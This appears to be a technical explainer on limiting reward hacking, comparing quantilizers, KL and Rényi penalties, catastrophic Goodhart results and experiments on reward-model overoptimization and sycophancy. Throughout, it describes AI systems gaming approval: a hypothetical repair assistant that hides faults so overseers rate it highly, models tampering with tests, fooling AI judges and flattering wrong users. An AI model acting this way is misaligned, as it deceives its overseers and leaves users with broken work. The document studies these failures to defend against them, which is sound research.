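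The reference policy may be a poor approximation of the human distribution H that a quantilizer needs. Web text comes from many authors, and it records what they published rather than what a careful programmer would do at a particular moment. The demonstrations may not come from humans. OpenThoughts, a public dataset in Lambert's survey, has 1.2 million examples distilled from another language model.

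Developers may also use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training because the penalty had begun to stall learning. Each replacement loosens the anchor. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(approval/β) again, so *n* rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/*n*. A repair assistant hides the fault in 0.3% of jobs after one round at β = 0.45, and in 17% after seven rounds at the same β, each anchored to the result of the last.

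### A limit on the average and a limit on every action

Suppose two repair assistants may each have a KL divergence from B of at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 always stays within this limit, because it makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under B, and the average of the log-ratios can't exceed the largest one. It hides the fault in 1% of jobs and scores 0.69.

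The KL-penalized assistant with β near 0.0635 earns the most approval within the same budget. It hides the fault in 18% of jobs, makes the excellent repair in 76% and the ordinary repair in 6%. Its average true value is −1.14, about 1.8 lower than the quantilizer's, and its predicted approval is about 0.015 higher.

The logarithm accounts for the difference. Raising the patch from 10 times its human rate to 178 times raises its log-ratio only from 2.3 to 5.2, and that log-ratio enters the average for just 18% of jobs. The assistant offsets the increase by occasionally making ordinary repairs, which the quantilizer never does.

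| β | KL from B (nats) | Hides the fault | Predicted approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (no optimization) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.9% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 4.9% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 0.0635 | 2.30 | 18% | 0.82 | −1.14 |
| 0.05 | 3.16 | 35% | 0.87 | −2.96 |

No setting of β helps much here. The best, around 0.45, beats the human by less than 0.005, and anything below about 0.26 is worse than the human. The example is unfavorable to the KL penalty because the one badly overrated action also has the highest rating, but approval exploitation tends to produce this arrangement. In a language-model experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every penalty weight tried.

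A KL budget limits how often an agent can cause a rare disaster, but the limit loosens slowly as the budget grows and tightens slowly as the disaster gets rarer. With a budget of 2.30 nats, an agent determined to hide the fault could do so in at most 43% of jobs if humans hid it once in a thousand jobs, and in at most 20% if humans hid it once in a million. In the one-in-a-million case, the quantilizer's limit would fall to one job in 100,000. An agent that only seeks approval wouldn't use its whole KL budget on the one-in-a-million patch, because excellent repairs earn nearly as much approval with much less KL divergence. It would hide the fault in about 0.3% of jobs, which is still some 3,000 times the human rate.

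If approval has a fixed scale, the KL penalty limits how much likelier any action can become than it is under the human-like policy. When ratings run from 0 to 1, no action becomes more than exp(1/β) times likelier, so guaranteeing a cap of 10 requires β to be at least 0.43. At that setting the assistant barely improves on the human, because the penalty also limits how much likelier the excellent repair becomes.

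### The family that contains both

A 2015 post, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, places both anchors in one family. Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α:

D_α(agent ‖ B) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ agent(*x*) × [agent(*x*)/B(*x*)]^(α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio. At α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average ratio, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. The higher the order, the more a few large ratios dominate.

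The post considers an agent that maximizes its expected score minus a multiple of this divergence from a base distribution. The best agent is the exponentially reweighted one at order 1 and a quantilizer at infinite order. Orders in between give intermediate behaviour, while orders below 1 move toward plain maximization. The post suggests using an estimate of the actions a human would take as the base distribution, so that the agent pursues its score in a somewhat human-like way. At finite orders, the agent may still find solutions a human would not, which the post illustrates with Sudoku.

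*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best agent for every order above 1. At order 2, which corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, the agent drops every action rated below some threshold *t* and multiplies the probability of each remaining action *x* by an amount proportional to approval(*x*) − *t*. This multiplier grows linearly with approval, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially. With the same budget of ln 10, the threshold in the repair example is about 0.60, and the patch's odds against the excellent repair double, whereas the KL penalty raised them 23-fold.

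| Anchor, with a budget of ln 10 | Hides the fault | Times the human rate | Predicted approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 (KL) | 18% | 178 | 0.82 | −1.14 |
| Order 2 | 2.0% | 20 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Infinite order (quantilizer) | 1.0% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving away from order 1. Order 2 avoids most of the damage and gives up little approval, even though it has no fixed cap on the ratio.

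### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how common extreme discrepancies are.

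*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if approval is heavy-tailed under B, then for any level of average approval, however high, and any KL divergence from B, however small, some agent reaches that level while staying within that divergence. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

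The proof constructs the agent by raising the total probability of all actions rated above a high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. These actions add at least about *c* to average approval, since each is rated above *t*. The KL divergence from B is roughly (*c*/*t*) × ln(1/tail), where "tail" is the probability that B takes such an action. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence approaches zero as *t* rises.

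We can compare two invented approval models, with *c* = 10. A human action's rating exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*³ in the heavy-tailed model and e^(−*t*) in the light-tailed one.

| Threshold *t* | Agent takes such actions | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of the time | 1.06 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 9.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.00 nats |

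In every row, the agent raises average approval by at least about 10. With the light tail, this always takes about 10 nats of KL divergence from the human-like policy. With the heavy tail, it takes almost none, because absurdly overrated actions, though rare, are common enough that the agent can get the same gain by choosing them slightly more often.

In the last row the agent behaves exactly like B in all but one decision in 100,000. If true value is light-tailed, its average must therefore return to its level under B. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which approval goes to infinity, the divergence goes to zero, and the people served gain nothing. The theorem covers language models that write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. The reweighting formula also fails in this case because its total Z is infinite for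 every β, so no best agent exists.

"Catastrophic" describes the method's failure better than the state of the world, since an agent with vanishing divergence and light-tailed true value also ends up no worse than B. The outcome could be much worse if harm itself is heavy-tailed, because the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, so some agents could cause arbitrarily large average harm at negligible KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the work, states that it can guarantee nothing when true value is heavy-tailed. A quantilizer keeps its guarantee however heavy the tail, as long as the human's average harm is finite.

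### Light tails help if the error is independent

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises average true value without limit if approval is true value plus an independent error, both value and error are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. Independence matters because exp((value + error)/β) is the product of one factor for value and one for error, so the agent reweights true value just as it would if the error didn't exist. If value and error are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, half of every gain in approval is a gain in true value. If the error's standard deviation is three times as large, the fraction is a tenth.

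However, independence probably fails in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The repair example has no tails, since it has only three actions, but the KL penalty still does badly there because the approval model's one large error is on the worst action.

A weaker condition, such as an error that averages zero at every level of true value, isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. Actions with a true value between −1 and 1 have normally distributed rating errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other actions have exact ratings. An extremely high rating almost always belongs to a mediocre action with a large positive error, because errors that large are more common than true values that large. Selecting for ever higher ratings therefore brings average true value back to zero.

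A lighter tail is not always less dangerous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and examines a light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. In that setting, the true goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, which is the reverse of the pattern under independence.

### What the tails of two reward models looked like

To test whether real approval models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

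Random sampling rarely produces extreme rewards, so the researchers also used an adversarial search to look for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, an agent could increase its reward far more by favouring ordinary well-rated text.

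These results are somewhat reassuring about the two models, but they measure the tail of the reward rather than the tail of its error. Kwa and colleagues think a light-tailed reward strongly suggests light-tailed error, since a heavy tail in the error would otherwise have to cancel out a heavy tail in the true value. Their search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. They suspect that experiments with small reward models still find quality falling under heavy optimization because error and true value are dependent, rather than because of heavy tails.

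### Would training actually end there?

The theorem proves that bad low-KL agents exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, approval and divergence would more likely both grow without limit, which might allow true value to grow too. They are more worried about designs that hold the divergence at a fixed level, as the 2019 method could. For example, an agent might be able to adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe each exploit is. Once severe exploits supply most of its approval, it loses little approval if its normal answers get worse, but a lot if it exploits errors less often.

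Bounded approval rules out the paradox. If ratings can't exceed 1, an action taken once in 100,000 decisions can't add 10 to the average. A fixed rating scale bounds approval automatically, and developers can also impose a bound by clipping the scores. But clipping can introduce a new error when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limit. Bounded approval also doesn't bound harm. The repair assistant loses more than a point per job on a scale that stops at 1.

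Another option is to keep approval unbounded and change the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any order above 1, a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in approval for a broad class of heavy tails, those falling at least as fast as e^(−*t*^θ) for some positive θ. Power-law tails such as 1/*t*³ fall more slowly, but Hölder's inequality shows that the gain is also limited for many of them. A budget of order 2 limits the gain if approval has a finite variance under B, and a ratio cap does so if approval has a finite average.

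They also tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping its sign. They scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. Under the KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed, while under orders 2 to 10 they generally rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar in a second experiment, where a policy searched for strings of tokens, often nonsense, that a reward model scores too highly.

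The comparison probably makes the higher orders look somewhat better than they are. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weight throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so an agent received at least as large a penalty for the same behaviour at order 10 as at order 1. Some of the added stability may have come from a larger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

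## How much approval exploitation have anchors prevented in experiments?

The most direct test of quantilizers on human behaviour is Carey's set of three computer games. In these games, copying people avoided most of the exploitation, and selecting among their actions clearly improved on copying in only one game. In language models, a KL penalty has often worked about as well as stopping training early, and sometimes worse.

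### Three games with a flawed reward

In each of Carey's games, the agent pursues one score while a different score measures how well it really plays. The first score stands in for predicted approval, although no overseer rated anything.

| Game | Human games | The agent's reward | True value | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
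| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward at the ankle | Staying upright and moving forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | The same score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces forever |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recorded games by the flawed reward, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. The imitator learned to copy the moves in all the recorded games. The optimizers were standard reinforcement learning agents trained on the flawed reward.

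In all three games, the optimizers earned a high flawed reward but a low true score, and the quantilizers beat them on true score. But in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did slightly worse than plain imitation, so copying people was enough to avoid exploiting the flawed reward. A quantilizer clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Larger values of q made little difference there.

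Video Pinball is the only game where Carey's theorem guarantees a minimum true score, because trapping the ball can only lower a game's true score relative to its in-game score. However, that minimum can be lower than the score imitation achieves. Selecting human games by the flawed reward helps when games with a higher flawed reward are also better games. This was true in Hopper, where human players who leaned forward more also tended to move well, so the top 1% of runs by lean were good runs. Falling over increased the flawed reward only for an optimizer that leaned in ways people didn't.

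In Video Pinball, the quantilizers' in-game score showed no clear trend as q fell, so they weren't reliably improving even on the score Carey had selected for. He says practice can fall short of the theory because the quantilizer sees only a sample of human play and its network only approximates the games it copies. Having few games to learn from probably made both problems worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 for Hopper.

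Carey's comparison leaves out an optimizer that starts as a copy of human players and then trains on the flawed reward for a limited time. Developers train language models in roughly this way, so the experiments on language models are a better guide to how much an anchor helps.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring approval exploitation takes many human ratings, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by treating the score of a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true value of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then took a language model fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, optimized it against a small reward model, and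 tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the change in gold score:

- Best-of-N: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* measures how quickly optimization helps at first, and *b* measures how quickly exploitation erodes the benefit. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*.

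The best-of-N gain peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 draws, it would disappear at 24 nats, which takes about 70 billion. The number of draws required therefore gives best-of-N some protection against over-optimization. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Reinforcement learning moves much further from its starting point for the same improvement, but it can cover that distance in an ordinary training run.

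Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the decline.

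Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their 2022 runs. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, an effect they compare to early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalized models scored higher on the small reward model but no higher on the gold model, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

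They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also discourages large steps away from the model's most recent version, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained.

### How much divergence a reward model can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should be safer to optimize against, but the improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simple model in which the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in true value can't exceed:

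σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. One limit arises because moving K nats away from the starting distribution can raise the average of normally distributed values by at most σ√(2K). The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest.

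The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6 nats.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and small reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Over that range of data, the best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(ln M). The pattern held for best-of-N and for the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty is meant to produce, even when label noise reversed a third of the comparisons. They have not yet tested it on human preferences or on models trained by reinforcement learning.

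In this analysis, the reward model goes wrong only because it lacks information. But in the repair example with the programmer's assistant, if reviewers can't see that a patch merely hides the fault, collecting more of their comparisons will only train the approval model to overrate the patch more confidently.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × approval). When λ is zero, it picks each answer with equal probability. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N, which always picks the highest-rated answer.

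*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with soft best-of-N on 60,000 summaries of a single text. The approval model was exactly right except for the top-rated answers, where higher approval meant lower true value. Under ordinary best-of-N, true value rose and then fell as N increased. When the approval model misranked only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best choice of λ scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards.

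That comparison gives both methods the same number of draws, but a developer could also avoid the decline by drawing fewer answers. In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on a gold model's labels and used them to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Choosing either N or λ well avoided the collapse. Soft selection's main advantage was that extra draws did no harm. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

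Soft selection doesn't always help. In the repair example, best-of-N reaches its highest true value, 0.59, at N = 10. Soft selection from 100 draws reaches at most about 0.52 at any λ, barely better than the human. Any λ large enough to give the excellent repair extra weight gives the patch even more whenever the patch is among the draws.

Khalaf and colleagues also argue that true value can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which would make the best setting easy to find. This is correct if answers get better as approval rises to some level and worse beyond it, but not for every pattern of errors. Suppose the top 0.01% of answers by approval are excellent, the rest of the top tenth are worthless, the next 40% are good, and the bottom half are worthless. True value would then rise over the first few draws, fall as N grew into the dozens, and recover once N reached the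 thousands.

Finding the best λ or N also requires samples of true value. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger but more expensive judge, which works only if that judge doesn't overrate the same answers.

### Errors that a gold model shares with people

An experiment with a gold model can detect only the errors that the small model makes in copying the gold model. Gao and colleagues say their design leaves out a second source of exploitation, the gap between what people choose and what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

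If a gold model learned to rate repairs from reviewers who saw only that the reported failure had gone away, it would also give the patch a perfect rating. As the assistant optimized harder, its gold score would climb from 0.53 to 1.0 while its real value fell from 0.52 to −10. The experimenters would see no peak in the gold score to indicate the decline.

Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Models have become far more capable since 2022. Average scores can also hide rare disasters. If an agent does something terrible once in 10,000 answers, a test of 800 answers has about a 92% chance of missing it.

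Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong, is a good test of errors that come from people. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's first answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

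On those prompts, best-of-N made a language model more sycophantic as N grew, but it made the model less sycophantic on the other prompts. A model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from.

The experiment varied N rather than the KL penalty, but Shapira and colleagues derive what a penalty would do. Suppose B agrees with a false belief with probability *p*. The best agent under a KL penalty of β then agrees more often by:

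*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / Z

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(approval/β) over B's agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. If agreeing answers get higher reward model scores on average, a strong penalty keeps the increase in agreement small but doesn't reverse it. A weaker penalty can turn a decrease into an increase, because a few agreeing answers with very high scores dominate *m*₁.

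The anchor also protects much better if it rarely flatters, although it can't correct the reward model's preference for flattery. Under a strong penalty and with the same gap in scores, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time shifts only about a twenty-fifth as far as one that starts out agreeing half the time.

### Tasks with a checkable answer

Some experiments use tasks where a program can check the true answer, so they don't need a gold model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the tests. The experimenters score the tests and the arithmetic separately, so they can count exactly how often the model cheats.

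Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) varied the KL penalty in an even simpler setting. They trained a small network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of each one.

In theory, optimal training with a KL penalty doesn't change the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong from that of the starting model. The checker rewards all accepted answers equally, so the penalty preserves their relative probabilities. Wrong answers can still become more common overall, because the agent learns to give more answers that pass.

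In the starting model, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training without a KL penalty cut this to about 2.5%. A wrong answer rewarded on one problem was penalized on the other 63, and the network learned to avoid it because it used the same parameters for every problem. A KL penalty of 0.3 brought the proportion back to about 13% and reduced the network's accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

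When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the proportion of accepted answers that were wrong rose by 60 percentage points at one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Reducing the learning rate to a third of that was enough on its own to prevent most of the cheating, as the proportion then rose by only about 3 points, which was within the margin of error.

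Li and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty helps only if the starting model's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty. Their network has only about 100,000 parameters, and they taught it the wrong answers beforehand. A large language model has to find exploits on its own, so these effect sizes may not carry over.

### Anchoring compared with stopping early

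Stopping a run early also keeps the model close to its starting point, so a fair test compares an anchored run with an unanchored run stopped at its best point. Some of the evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to summarize posts and follow general instructions, then used a gold model to compare their answers with human-written ones. The table shows how often each model's answer won.

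| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | After ordinary training | After sign-certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

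Ordinary training improved the summaries but left both instruction-following models worse than when they started. The last column shows Ono and colleagues' method, which estimates how small a change to the reward model would switch each answer from above average to below average, or the reverse. Training then gives less weight to the answers that would switch most easily, or even pushes against the reward model's scores for them.

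The smallest summarization model had a KL penalty of 0.01 in both ordinary and sign-certified training. Under ordinary training, its gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, then declined as the model moved well past that point despite the penalty. Even at its peak, the score was below the one sign-certified training reached. With a penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods, so the larger penalty was useful but not sufficient on its own.

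A divergence of 100 nats is also extremely loose, since a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can diverge by at most 2.3 nats. The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat, because some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning can come from changes unrelated to the reward. Even so, poor results at 100 nats are weak evidence against a tight anchor.

Other ways of restraining training can work better than a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the penalty with a method that steers training away from places where a small change to the model's parameters would change the reward sharply. This method outperformed the penalty on human-preference tasks and mathematics problems, and stopped a model from fooling an AI judge that graded its answers. They also found that repeatedly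 moving the KL anchor to a recent version of the model improved summaries, even though this loosens the anchor.

These results suggest that much of a KL penalty's benefit comes from restraining the search rather than from keeping the model near human behaviour in particular. But all these models started from some form of imitation, so the experiments don't show how the same restraints would work without it. Ackermann and colleagues also say their method may not prevent a model from settling in a broad region that the reward model consistently overrates.

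Early stopping has its own weakness, which is that someone has to know when to stop. Ono and colleagues used the gold score to choose the settings for every method, but a developer with real users doesn't have that score. If the patch that hides the fault fools the overseer, approval keeps rising and gives the developer no reason to stop. A quantilizer's ratio cap holds whether or not anyone notices the error. None of these language-model experiments compared a quantilizer with an early-stopped run at the same level of approval, so they don't show how much this advantage matters in practice.

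## How does the protection weaken as the imitation gets worse?

So far we have assumed that the imitation model B perfectly copies the human distribution H. When B differs from H, a quantilizer can multiply B's errors by up to 1/q, just as it can multiply human mistakes. An error too small for ordinary prediction tests to detect can then make the agent worse than the people it imitates.

### The same multiplier applies to imitation errors

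The *total variation* between H and B, written *e*, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. If *e* is 0.01, any set of actions is at most one percentage point more likely under B than under H.

Take any set S of bad actions. A quantilizer picks from S with probability at most B(S)/q, and B(S) is at most H(S) + *e*. Therefore:

agent(S) ≤ (H(S) + *e*) / q

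With *e* = 0, this is the earlier guarantee. When *e* is much larger than H(S), people's carefulness hardly affects the limit. In the earlier example, people would seize control of a resource once in a million decisions. An *e* of 0.001 raises the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 from one decision in 10,000 to about one in ten.

The limit on average harm weakens more. If no action can cause more than C harm, the agent's expected harm is at most (the human's expected harm + *e* × C)/q. The original guarantee didn't need a maximum C. Without one, even a tiny imitation error on a sufficiently harmful action can make the average harm arbitrarily large.

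A KL penalty passes on errors in B in the same way. If B makes an action ten times too likely, the agent's odds of taking it are also ten times too high.

These are worst cases. B might put 1% of its probability on code that doesn't compile, and this would do no harm because the approval model would rank that code last. Imitation errors are dangerous when they fall on actions the approval model overrates.

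### Two opposite errors

*Spurious probability* is the amount by which B's probability for an action exceeds the probability that people take it. In the repair example, suppose B gives the patch that hides the fault a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the ordinary repair 0.890 instead of 0.899. At q = 0.1, the patch fills a tenth of the shortlist, so the assistant hides the fault in 10% of jobs and scores −0.28, the same as a quantilizer with a perfect B and q = 0.01.

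The total variation here is 0.009, and the limit of (0.001 + 0.009)/0.1 is exactly 10%, so this is the worst case for an error of that size. No choice of q lets the assistant match the human's score of 0.52. Its best option is pure imitation, which scores 0.43. Even with the gentlest KL penalty in the earlier table, β = 0.45, the score falls from 0.52 to 0.27.

*Missing probability* is the opposite error, in which B gives an action too little probability. Suppose B gives the excellent repair a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the ordinary repair 0.989, and the patch its correct 0.001. At q = 0.1, excellent repairs make up only 10% of the assistant's shortlist, and ordinary ones make up 89%. The assistant scores 0.43 and still hides the fault in 1% of jobs.

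This agent looks disappointing rather than dangerous, so the designer will be tempted to select harder. Lowering q to 0.011 removes the ordinary repairs and raises predicted approval to 0.82, slightly above what a perfect B achieved at q = 0.1. It also raises the share of jobs with a hidden fault to 9%.

| Imitation model | KL(H ‖ B), nats | q | Hides the fault | Predicted approval | True value |
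|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Patch ten times too likely | 0.007 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| Excellent repair ten times too rare | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Excellent repair ten times too rare | 0.14 | 0.011 | 9% | 0.82 | −0.18 |

Best-of-N has the same problem. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) measures a base model's quality by its *coverage*, meaning how often it produces the best responses, and the number of draws best-of-N needs depends on this coverage. With a perfect B, ten draws have a 65% chance of including an excellent repair. If B makes excellent repairs ten times too rare, reaching 65% takes about 105 draws, and the chance that the patch is among them rises from 1% to 10%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-N can return only what the base model produces, so its chance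 of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. That chance rises if B gives the exploit spurious probability, and the designer may also raise it by using more draws to make up for probability missing from good responses.

### Rare actions hardly affect prediction loss

An imitation model learns by minimizing its average prediction loss, which is the average of −ln B(*x*) over the actions people took. This loss equals KL(H ‖ B) plus a constant that reflects how unpredictable people are. In the repair example, the constant is 0.333 nats.

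The loss weights each action by how often people take it, so the patch has very little effect on it. Making the patch ten times too likely raises the loss only from 0.333 to 0.340. If a designer measured the loss on 1,000 new human repairs, chance would typically move the result by about 0.02, three times as much as this error does.

The loss is also larger for the less harmful error. The missing excellent repairs add 0.14 nats to the loss, about 21 times as much as the spurious patch, but the spurious patch does far more damage at q = 0.1.

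The same asymmetry appears in any model that learns this way. If B gives a 1% probability to an action people never take, the loss rises by only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, but if B gives zero probability to something people do, the loss is infinite. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) describes how a model that minimizes the divergence averaged over the demonstrations tends to cover everything the demonstrators do, whereas averaging over the model's own choices makes it concentrate on part of their behaviour. With limited data, a model trained to cover everything will probably include some things that nobody does.

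LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, found both errors together. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they used one language model to define an artificial language, trained other models on a million sentences sampled from it, and compared their probabilities with the original model's. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, with larger errors for rarer sentences. To find out which sequences were given too much probability, they altered genuine sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions. The model they tested overestimated the probability of the heavily altered sentences, even after training on 30 million sentences.

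Those models were small by current standards, and damaged sentences are mostly harmless to an anchored agent unless its approval model scores them highly. However, imitation was easier in this experiment than it would be with real people, because most of the new models had the same architecture as the model they were copying.

To beat the average human at q = 0.1, the assistant must choose the patch less than 2.6% of the time, so B must give the patch a probability under 0.26%. A designer who knew nothing but B's prediction loss could be sure of this only if the loss were within about 0.0006 nats of the best possible.

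Sampling from B directly is a better test, but it needs many samples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a model gives no correct answer in 1,024 draws, its true rate of correct answers could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence. By the same arithmetic, if 1,024 repairs from B included no patches, the assistant could still be hiding the fault in as many as 2.9% of jobs. The person checking those repairs would also have to recognize a patch, which the overseer in this example can't do.

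Researchers have a better measure for missing probability than for spurious probability. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of human behaviour that B makes at least N times too rare. This share is at most KL(H ‖ B)/ln(N/*e*), where *e* here is the base of natural logarithms. For the missing excellent repairs and N = 10, the formula gives an upper bound of 11%, and the true share is 10%.

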